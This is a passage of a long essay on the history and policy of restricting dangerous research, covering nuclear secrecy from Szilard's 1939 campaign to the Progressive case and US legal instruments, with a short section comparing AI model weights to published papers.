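# Restricting dangerous research and AI capabilities: the policy record and the problem of coordinating many researchers

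## What can be restricted, and who can restrict it

Some scientific results, data sets and computer programs can do serious harm if they circulate freely. Scientists, journals, companies and governments have therefore sometimes delayed papers, removed the methods from them, stopped experiments, or let only chosen people use the results. The best-known cases come from nuclear physics, genetic engineering, virology and cryptography, and in recent years developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have had to decide whether to restrict their models. Usually several groups have the same result or are close to it, and each decides separately whether to restrict it.

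Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. In the United States, the phrase first meant work with both civilian and military applications, with nuclear physics as the standard example, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). It came to include biology after the terrorist attacks of the 1990s and the anthrax letters of 2001. Taken literally, the term covers almost everything biologists do, so the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the US government set up in 2005, defined a smaller class. It called this class "dual use research of concern", meaning work that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The scope of this definition depends heavily on the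 word "directly", and people disagree about how much the word covers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines the wider term, information hazard, as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of his types matter here. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as the knowledge that a fission bomb is possible, from which a capable team can work out the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a danger, even when the facts are already published. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to consider, and a worried expert who points out the worst one makes it easier to find.

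The types need different handling. An editor can delete a sequence from a paper, but deletion does not help if the title alone reveals the dangerous information. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. But he expressly did not weigh the harms he catalogued against the benefits of openness, so his typology alone cannot justify withholding anything.

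### Five points of control

Research can be restricted at five points. A funder can decline to pay for the work. The work itself can be stopped or allowed only on certain terms, such as the use of a more secure laboratory. Authors or editors can withhold the paper, or only the part a reader would need to repeat the experiment. Those who hold the full result can share it with selected readers only. If the research produces a working tool, whoever has the tool can decide who gets access to it.

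Restricting research early leaves less time for results to spread. A National Research Council committee led by Gerald Fink argued in the early 2000s that by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, its authors may already have presented early results at meetings and discussed them with colleagues. Researchers' careers also depend on publishing, so journal submission is a bad time to start refusing work. But a funder reading a proposal does not know what the experiment will show.

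It is hard to tell how much dangerous research is caught at the publication stage. The biosecurity board reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. Some observers think this suggests there is no significant problem, while others think it suggests nobody is finding the dangerous papers. Journals do not pool figures on what they reject or cut for security reasons, so the National Academies committee could not tell who was right.

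### The instruments and their holders

The US Congress's own research office listed the legal means of limiting scientific communication in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Science, Technology, and the First Amendment* (1988). Some of the rules have changed since, but the list is still a good place to start. With journals and funders added, it looks like this:

| Instrument | Who holds it | Where it mainly acts | Whom it misses |
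|---|---|---|---|
| Self-restraint | The researchers or company with the result | Any point | Anyone who disagrees |
| Editorial refusal | Journal editors | Publication | Authors who publish elsewhere |
| Funding conditions | Public and private funders | Funding, conduct | Work that someone else pays for |
| Contracts | Employers, funders, agencies that share secrets | Publication, circulation | People who never signed |
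| Classification | The president and authorised officials | Conduct, publication, circulation | Most private research |
| Invention secrecy orders | The patent commissioner, at an agency's request | Publication | Inventors who seek no patent |
| Export control | Chiefly the Commerce and State Departments | Circulation, access to tools | Foreign groups with the same result |
| Injunction | Courts, at the government's request | Publication | Publishers outside the court's reach |

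Self-restraint is the quickest of these, but it depends entirely on the judgement of whoever holds the result. In 2013 researchers at California's health department found a new strain of the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic data because they knew of no antidote. Existing antitoxins were later found to work.

Journal editors can refuse to publish dangerous research, but they have no agreed rule for deciding when to do so. After the anthrax letters, the editors of major life-science journals declared jointly that an editor may occasionally conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefit to society, and that the authors should then change the paper or the journal should not print it. They admitted that they could not identify such papers with lists or definitions, and the National Academies committee found no agreed guidelines in 2017 either. Government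 officials can pressure editors but cannot command them. In 2005, a letter from a senior US health official led the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to delay publishing a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the milk supply. After representatives of the journal and the Academy met government experts and heard their objections, the Academy published the article as originally accepted.

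Contracts can impose tighter restrictions because the person has consented to them. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court found no constitutional obstacle to enforcing a former CIA employee's promise to submit his writings for review before publication. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that by the end of 1985 more than 290,000 people had signed lifetime agreements of this kind with the US government, and that reviewers had received more than 14,000 speeches and articles.

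Classification is stricter still, since it bars all unauthorised access, but its coverage is limited. It rests mostly on presidential orders, and the order in force in 1988 applied to information that the government owned, produced, commissioned or controlled. Officials had generally not tried to extend it to scientists working with private money. Information about nuclear weapons is the exception, because US law treats it as Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists.

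Export control reaches further into ordinary scientific life, since telling a foreigner something can count as an export even within the United States. In 1980 the Commerce Department told the American Vacuum Society that its meeting on a type of computer memory fell under export licensing because foreigners were expected to attend. The society withdrew its invitations to Hungarian, Polish and Soviet scientists. Chinese scientists who were already travelling were admitted after promising in writing not to share what they learned with nationals of 19 countries. Two years later, days before a conference on optical engineering, the Defense Department objected to a number of papers, and a hundred were dropped from the programme. Many of them later passed review and were published, though some did involve classified work. An official of the society that held the conference thought its members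 had probably panicked. Vague rules with heavy penalties tend to make people withhold more than the rules require.

The United States has little power to restrict the work of foreign scientists in their own countries. In February 1987, at the US Army's request, the patent commissioner imposed a secrecy order on an Israeli mathematician's patent application for a method used in cryptography. The order required the mathematician to recover and destroy all related materials. Officials soon withdrew it because the United States cannot classify what foreigners do in their own country.

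### Why American courts resist prior restraint

A government that wants to stop a dangerous paper might ask a judge to forbid its publication in advance. Such an order is called a prior restraint, and American courts very rarely allow one. Justia's legal commentary *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* traces this aversion to the English licensing system, under which nobody could print without the approval of state or church until it expired in 1695. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a state law that let judges permanently bar a newspaper from printing scandalous and defamatory matter. Chief Justice Hughes held that the proper remedy for abuse of the press was punishment after publication. The Court later gave another reason: a prior restraint silences people before anyone has properly determined that the Constitution does not protect their speech.

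The leading case on national security is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), in which the government tried to stop two newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The justices ruled against the government six to three, repeating that prior restraint bears a "heavy presumption" against its validity. But at least five of the nine accepted that some restraint could be lawful. Justice Stewart would have allowed it where disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and Justice Brennan only on proof of a harm comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea.

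Dangerous science fits these tests badly. The harm from a paper on a pathogen depends on some unknown reader with the skill, materials and wish to misuse it, perhaps years later. That risk may be serious but still fall far short of "surely" or "immediate". Hughes's remedy, punishment after publication, does little good if the damage comes from the text being available. A federal judge did grant an injunction against a magazine article in 1979, but the article was about the hydrogen bomb, and no higher court reviewed the order. When the Office of Technology Assessment examined the law in 1988, it was unsettled whether scientific communication has the same full constitutional protection as political speech. The US government has mostly avoided the problem by using funding, contracts and secrecy at the source.

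### What the 1980s settled about unclassified research

In the early 1980s officials worried that the Soviet Union was building weapons with American science. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The National Academies published the study as *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually known as the Corson report. The panel agreed that a great deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but found that very little of it had come from universities or open publication. It also thought controls would slow American research and keep good people out of it, and it preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy".

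They recommended no restriction of any kind on university research unless it involved a technology that met four tests at once:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit.
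- The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other possible sources are friendly nations with equally secure controls.

Research that met all four criteria could be classified. For a narrow "grey area" where classification would go too far, the National Academies panel proposed written agreements. Under these agreements, the most a funding agency could ask was that authors send it their manuscript at the same time as they sent it to the publisher. The agency would then have 60 days to seek changes, but the panel insisted that it have no power to order them.

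The Defense Department rejected the middle category. Its officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that the four tests were too difficult to apply, and that they would keep to the rule of not restricting unclassified university research. President Reagan made something close to that rule national policy on 21 September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", which is basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. These results are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the government is to use classification, which the agency has to consider before it awards the grant.

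The directive made an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which included the export control acts. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described this as a loophole. The worry was reasonable, but in 1986 the Commerce Department exempted fundamental research from its export rules, using the directive's definition. The directive's principle still held in 2010, when a Defense Department memorandum, published by the Federation of American Scientists, again called classification "the only appropriate mechanism". The National Academies have noted that the newer label of "controlled unclassified information" has since made the boundary between restricted and unrestricted research less clear.

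The directive offers nothing between secrecy and full publication. This leaves a gap in biology, where a paper on a virus can be dangerous even if it is unclassified and funded by a health agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* says the publications causing concern at the time fell outside the fields that classification and export control had traditionally covered, and that it was unclear how well those tools would work there.

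### How a model differs from a paper

These rules were developed mainly for documents and equipment, and an AI model is not quite either. Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and modify them. A reader of a paper has to understand it, acquire the materials and make the method work, often after failed attempts. Someone who downloads weights needs only computers that can run the model to have a working tool, and can retrain it to remove any safeguards the developer built in. The developer cannot recall copies that are already on other people's machines.

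The alternative is structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled service without receiving the model itself. The provider can refuse requests, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Journals have no equivalent control over published papers, since retracting a paper doesn't erase what readers learned from it. Withdrawing a model also has limits, because users keep the output they already have, a thief may have copied the weights, and rivals have learned that the capability is possible, which is an example of Bostrom's idea hazard.

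*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that non-physical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. Four cases are a small sample, but the conclusion applies to AI because model weights are files, which are very easy to copy. The computers that train and run large models are physical, which is one reason the US government put export controls on advanced hardware.

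The 1985 settlement also gives little guidance on models that companies build with their own money. Its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development, and agencies have no federal grant to which they could attach conditions. Unless some other law applies, the company decides whether to release the model.

### Two questions

All the cases, from fission to AI, raise two questions. The first is whether releasing a result would do net harm, after accounting for people who would use it for protection or further research. The second is whether anything can get the many independent holders of the result to act on the answer.

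The Corson panel's first three tests concern how much an adversary would gain from a technology, and how soon. The fourth is whether anyone else could release the same technology. If someone could, the panel saw no point in restricting American universities, however dangerous the technology. Having several holders is a problem even when they all mean well. If any one of them can release a result alone, whoever is most optimistic about releasing it decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

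## Nuclear physics, from voluntary silence to secrecy by law

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron, one of the particles that make up atomic nuclei, could split a uranium nucleus in two and release a great deal of energy. If each split (a fission) also released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split other nuclei, releasing still more neutrons in a chain reaction. A chain reaction might run a power station or make an enormously powerful bomb. Nobody yet knew whether fission released any neutrons, and very few laboratories had the means to find out.

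The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for more than five years by then. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart (1976), uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did about them. In 1935 Szilard wrote to the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected most people to think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction would not work. They were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

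Szilard also patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart treats the patent as an attempt to control how others used the work. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014) that Szilard never thought a patent would stop the Germans and mainly wanted to get British officials interested. Wellerstein also thinks people in 1935 had some reason to regard Szilard as a crank, because he wanted precautions against a process nobody had observed.

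### The attempt of 1939

When the news of fission arrived, Szilard was unemployed in New York and talking to physicists at Columbia University, most importantly Enrico Fermi, who had just fled Fascist Italy. Szilard told him that fission work should stay secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

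On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who led the strongest French group. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that nothing be published if fission turned out to release neutrons. The letter, which survives in their correspondence, is much weaker. Szilard wrote that some physicists in New York had discussed withholding results and had reached "no definite conclusions", and that he would send a cable if they did. He asked for Joliot-Curie's opinion but did not ask him to withhold anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his work on fission but not secrecy.

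When no cable came for weeks, the French team assumed the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. They believed laboratories everywhere were seeking the same result, but according to Weart, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment.

The Columbia physicists had found the neutrons independently. They finished writing up their results on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, urged Fermi to keep the results secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers.

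Then the group heard about the French article. Fermi concluded that there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard replied that the most important fact, the average number of neutrons per fission, was still unpublished. He also thought that continued silence by the Americans would put pressure on the French, since the Americans could read Joliot-Curie's results while he could not read theirs. They referred the dispute to George Pegram, a senior physicist who looked after the group's interests at Columbia, and he took his time deciding.

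While Pegram was deciding, Szilard's friends built a coalition. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed scheme to Hans Halban, a friend on the Paris team. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that the journals could certify who had found what first. The journals would delay printing until it was certain that publication would do no harm, and authors would meanwhile circulate manuscripts among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark.

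A surprising number of people agreed. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the most eminent nuclear theorist of the time, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep the results from military experts. He still drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back its results. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, joined the plan too, but the organisers still needed the French to agree.

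### Why Paris published anyway

The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news agency, Science Service, had already told the press in February about neutron work at the Carnegie Institution. Szilard cabled back that the Carnegie group had only seen neutrons that appear some seconds after fission, a harmless side effect, and had since agreed to cooperate. He asked whether the French would delay publication too. Joliot-Curie answered that he had studied the question and his opinion was "to publish now".

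The press report was probably a small part of the reason. Weart lists several others from the team's later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy in principle. He and his colleagues thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that nuclear power was much closer. They needed money to develop nuclear power and expected trouble raising it if someone else published first. The request also seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, and the team might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. They also doubted that papers passing between four countries could be kept out of Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely already understood the importance of chain reactions.

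Later in April, Joliot-Curie wrote to Szilard that he supported an agreement in principle, but that it would have to include every laboratory able to work on the question. The condition was sensible, but nobody could meet it because some of those laboratories were in Germany, the country that had prompted the proposal.

Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, says instead that Joliot-Curie refused, apparently because the *Physical Review* had printed one letter sent in before all the Americans had joined. The cables cite the press report, which supports Weart's explanation. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history page, attributes the collapse largely to Joliot-Curie's refusal, but the Americans had made it easy for him to refuse. Their first letter was vague, the promised cable took two months, and the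 physicist he would most likely have listened to had written to him without mentioning the plan.

After the refusal, Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia group told the *Physical Review* to print. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The modern value is about 2.5, but the estimate still convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French article prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, and that Szilard's scheme had come "within an inch of success".

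That last judgement seems too generous to the scheme. Weart's own list of discoveries shows that between June 1939 and February 1940 physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out, without publishing it, that a reactor was possible if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons. This is independent rediscovery, in which one group finds a result without access to another's withheld work. A French agreement could have delayed the letters to the German ministries, perhaps by months, which would have mattered in 1939, but it seems unlikely that it could have kept German physicists from the idea.

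### The Breit committee

Szilard had failed to stop physicists from publishing on fission, but after war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped, while Americans mostly continued. Szilard tried to get the US government's new uranium committee to take up secrecy. He proposed a fund to supplement the salaries of young physicists who gave up publication, since they had not yet made their names and would lose the most. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting in late April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

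Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own long paper on reactors, and he persuaded Fermi's student Herbert Anderson to hold back a doctoral thesis already in proof. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn, in steps, into a new element (plutonium) that could itself undergo fission. Szilard (1940) recorded in a memorandum that Turner was willing to delay publication, and the paper was held back.

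On 15 June, however, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced the element neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. They were studying elements heavier than uranium and did not see that their result had any bearing on fission. Asking researchers to withhold results they thought dangerous could not have stopped this letter, because McMillan and Abelson did not think their result was dangerous. Physicists protested from as far away as Britain, and the protests helped settle the argument in favour of committee review.

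Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already setting one up. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and he used his place in its research arm, the National Research Council, to argue for censorship. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to a meeting in April 1940, while Weart puts his campaign around the beginning of June. NIST's *World War II Research*, an official history of the Bureau of Standards, says only that control of the journals took effect after Hitler's April invasion of Denmark and Norway.

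Smyth describes the procedure. A general Reference Committee covered every field of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium, whose members included Pegram and Szilard's ally Eugene Wigner. When an editor doubted whether a paper on fission should appear, he sent a copy to Breit, directly or through the main committee's chairman. Breit usually circulated it to the members by post and told the editor the result. The subcommittee cleared harmless papers for publication and sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, each with its original date and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

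Participation was voluntary, and Smyth reports complete cooperation. Within a few weeks Breit had American fission research under control, more than a year before the United States entered the war. Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley submitted two letters to the *Physical Review* when it discovered plutonium, and that the details stayed out of print until after the war. The journal then printed the letters with their 1941 dates of receipt.

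The preserved dates removed a strong reason to refuse, since a physicist could keep quiet without losing priority to a rival who published. But they can't fully explain why physicists agreed, because Weisskopf's 1939 cable had offered the same protection and the French had still refused.

Several other things had changed by the summer of 1940. France was falling, and physicists who had opposed secrecy changed their minds. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The request now came from a committee of the National Academy and went to a small number of editors, so it no longer depended on friends persuading each laboratory. An editor could also catch a paper whose author did not know it was sensitive. Breit did not need agreement from Paris, because the war had already stopped the other main groups from publishing.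 An arrangement among American journals therefore closed the largest remaining gap.

The voluntary system also had to handle a full load of papers only briefly. Smyth notes that war work soon absorbed most American physicists, and the number of papers reaching the committee fell almost to nothing.

### The graphite measurement

The strongest claim for the benefits of silence concerns a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The reactors that physicists were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap, while the main alternative, heavy water, was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had given up on secrecy a year earlier, then made the same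 request, and Fermi complied.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg tested German graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. The German project turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart argues that if Fermi's value had been published, the course of the Second World War "might conceivably have been changed". *Piles of piles* (2020), which compares the reactor experiments of several countries, still says that Bothe's experiment had "profound consequences" for the German programme.

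Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the idea that a mistake by Bothe misdirected the German project. They translated the German wartime reports and simulated his experiment on a computer. Bothe's figures were off by about a fifth, mainly because he used a wrong value for how neutrons scatter from carbon, which the Americans also used. The air gaps that Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, later blamed made almost no difference. The problem was boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons very strongly, and Bothe's graphite contained more of it than any graphite Fermi's group considered. The Americans had access to an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while the German manufacturer lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and had to use worse material as the war went on. Park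 and colleagues conclude that dropping graphite was rational given what Germany could make.

This makes Weart's claim much weaker. The Germans might have learned from a published American value that the problem was their graphite and not carbon itself. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months of Bothe's test, and the project still gave up on graphite in February 1942. EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* (2025), a summary of the same research, adds that Fermi's tests in January 1941 were as discouraging as Bothe's, and that the Pennsylvania coke turned up only later that year. This is hard to reconcile with the very favourable result Weart reports for 1940, and it suggests that the withheld number was less decisive than his claim requires. Withholding it was still reasonable in 1940, when nobody in New York could know what graphite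 the Germans had. It may have delayed the German project somewhat, but the evidence that it changed the project's direction is poor.

The silence also affected people the Americans did not want to mislead. The French physicists who escaped to Britain in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and Weart reports that the British followed them and considered carbon an unlikely choice. He thinks Anderson and Fermi's measurement could have changed their minds as well.

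### What the silence gave away

Readers may notice when papers on a subject stop appearing. The Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes undergoes fission without a neutron to start it, and published the finding in the *Physical Review* in 1940. In 1942 Flerov, by then an officer in the Red Army, saw that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet research resume. Scientific Russia's short anniversary article, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, gives this account and adds that the army recalled him from the front in 1943 after intelligence reports had confirmed the Western work.

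The bookseller and blogger John Ptak repeats a related claim from the American physicist Herbert York, who took it from a Soviet historian. According to this claim, the lack of any American response to the 1940 discovery helped convince the Soviets that a secret project existed. Such a result would normally have led to a string of follow-up papers within months.

Flerov's reasoning was sound, and the evidence for it was easy to find. The National Academy had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications. TIME reported this in a short item that also mentioned secret research at the University of California and said the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because it had so little open research left to print.

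It is much less clear that the inference changed Soviet policy. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit intelligence reports that reached the Kremlin soon after the German invasion of June 1941 and described large British and American efforts. The Wilson Center, which publishes documents from the Soviet project, says both scientists and intelligence reports pushed Stalin into starting a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943. Some Soviet physicists had not needed a hint from the journals. The Ukrainian physicist V.A. Maslov asked the defence commissar to organise military work on atomic energy more than a year before Flerov wrote (Maslov 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*).

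Flerov's letter is good evidence that silence can reveal a secret project, but only weak evidence that the silence did much damage in this case, because the spies had better information. The risk is greatest when a field that has been publishing heavily stops all at once, especially if the researchers who stop are the ones everyone else reads. Breit's committee kept letting innocuous papers through, which might have disguised the gap a little, but soon too few papers of any kind were appearing for that to help.

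### From a wartime habit to Restricted Data

Wellerstein describes nuclear secrecy as growing gradually between 1939 and 1943. Individuals censored themselves first, then the physics journals did it for the community. Civilian government agencies took over as they began to fund the work, and the Army followed when it took charge of building the bomb. He thinks the censorship campaign was Szilard's most important contribution, and that the Einstein letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard helped arrange, mattered less than popular histories claim. The campaign failed to stop publication in 1939, but it got physicists used to security review and led to lasting institutions. Weart puts more weight on what the silence kept from Germany. Wellerstein's emphasis is easier to defend if the newer work on graphite is right.

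The physicists who set up the system expected it to be temporary, and even military planners thought that most of the secrecy would end shortly after the war. The first official step was a large disclosure. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released a general account of the project's science and organisation by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth wanted citizens to know enough to take part in decisions about the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, knew that thousands of scientists would want to talk, and he also wanted the report to show them how much they could say. His foreword warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties. A Moscow publisher brought out a Russian translation soon afterwards, so the Soviet project also benefited from the disclosure.

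Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told President Truman in September 1945 that broad scientific secrecy would not work. In a memorandum that Wellerstein quoted to Grace, he wrote that the government could not hide a scientific secret from the Russians without also hiding it from most American scientists. He said the real secret lay in the manufacturing processes and the details of how the bombs were built. Nine young physicists in Philadelphia made a similar point in a manuscript on the futility of scientific secrecy. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein 2012) describes how the manuscript quickly became a test of what people were free to say in the nuclear age.

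In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress moved the nuclear programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Data left the category only if the Commission decided that publishing it would not harm national security.

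Ordinarily, information becomes secret when an official decides to classify it. Under the Act, information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the start, until an official decides to release it. On its face, the definition applies regardless of who produced the information or where, so it covers what a private citizen works out at home without having seen a government document. People later called this "born secret", though the phrase is not in the Act. The maximum penalty for passing on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States was death.

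The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 loosened the system of secrecy but kept its principle. President Eisenhower wanted private companies to build reactors and allies to share in the technology, which was impractical while nearly everything about nuclear power was secret. The new Act allowed companies access to some Restricted Data under permits, made exchanges with allies easier, and required the Commission to keep reviewing what it could release. It also added weapon design by name to the definition of Restricted Data, and let the government ask a court for an order against anyone about to disclose such data. The government first tried this against the press 25 years later.

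Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's later book, describes nuclear secrecy as powerful but "messy, inconsistent, and often self-defeating". The government's eventual lawsuit against a publisher showed all of these traits.

### United States v. The Progressive

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to print an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had never held a security clearance, said he had pieced it together from published sources, interviews and authorised visits to weapons factories. He and his editors opposed the arms race and wanted to show that official secrecy did more to shield the weapons programme from public debate than to protect the country from its enemies.

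The magazine sent the text to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's duties, and asked it to check the facts. The department replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government went to court. Judge Robert Warren imposed a prior restraint through a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

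The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public or followed from what was public. The government answered that the law covers Restricted Data whatever its source, and that a writer could reveal something new by selecting and combining the right facts, even if each was available somewhere. Scientists gave evidence for both sides. Some of that evidence stayed secret, so Morland and his editors could not see the whole case against them.

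Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a lot of money. But he found that it contained ideas that were not in public circulation and might help a medium-sized country develop the weapon faster. He saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren gave three reasons why the Supreme Court's 1971 refusal to block publication of the Pentagon Papers did not decide Morland's case. The Pentagon Papers were historical, the government had not shown convincingly how printing them would hurt national security, and it had no statute that specifically authorised an injunction. In Morland's case the government had the Atomic Energy Act, and Warren read the Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data as covering publication in a magazine. He added that he would have granted the injunction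 even without the Act, because the likely harm met Justice Stewart's test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his findings. Stewart had required damage that would "surely" result, and Warren had found only that the article might save some unnamed country some time. His decision depended instead on comparing two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but the result of wrongly allowing it might be nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights left to exercise. This is a reasonable way to think about a very large harm, but the argument applies equally to tiny and large probabilities, so it gives a judge no way to decide when a risk is too small to justify censorship.

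The secret got out while the magazine was appealing. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government report with sensitive weapons information on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos, where officials had placed it after declassifying it by mistake. Warren refused the magazine's request to lift the injunction. Meanwhile, the lawsuit had made the article famous, and people who had never thought about the subject tried to work out what the article contained.

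One of them was Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California. In August he wrote a long letter to Senator Charles Percy, complaining that government scientists had already given away the same information without punishment and setting out his own account of the weapon. He sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student paper in Berkeley that planned to print the letter, but on 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, a paper in *The Progressive*'s home town, printed it first. The government dropped its case the next day. It had kept *The Progressive* from publishing Morland's article for six months, but it could not stop a letter that newspapers across the country already had. The magazine ran the article in its November issue, and the government prosecuted nobody.

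The appeals court had heard arguments only days before the *Press Connection* went to print. Once the government withdrew, the court had no dispute left to decide and dismissed the appeal. Warren's opinion therefore remained the ruling of a single trial judge on a preliminary order. The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can make an idea secret when a private person works it out from public sources, and the definition of Restricted Data is still law.

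## Biologists who paused their own work: recombinant DNA and mirror life

In 1974 a group of biologists published their worries in a journal and asked everyone in their field not to do certain experiments. The physicists of 1939 and 1940 had continued their experiments but tried to keep the results secret.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They cut DNA at chosen points, joined the pieces and put them into a bacterium, which copied the new DNA each time it divided. Scientists at a conference in 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already shelved an experiment with DNA from a monkey tumour virus after colleagues objected. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,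 1973-1980*, Berg convened seven scientists at MIT in April 1974, and they wrote an open letter.

### The Berg letter

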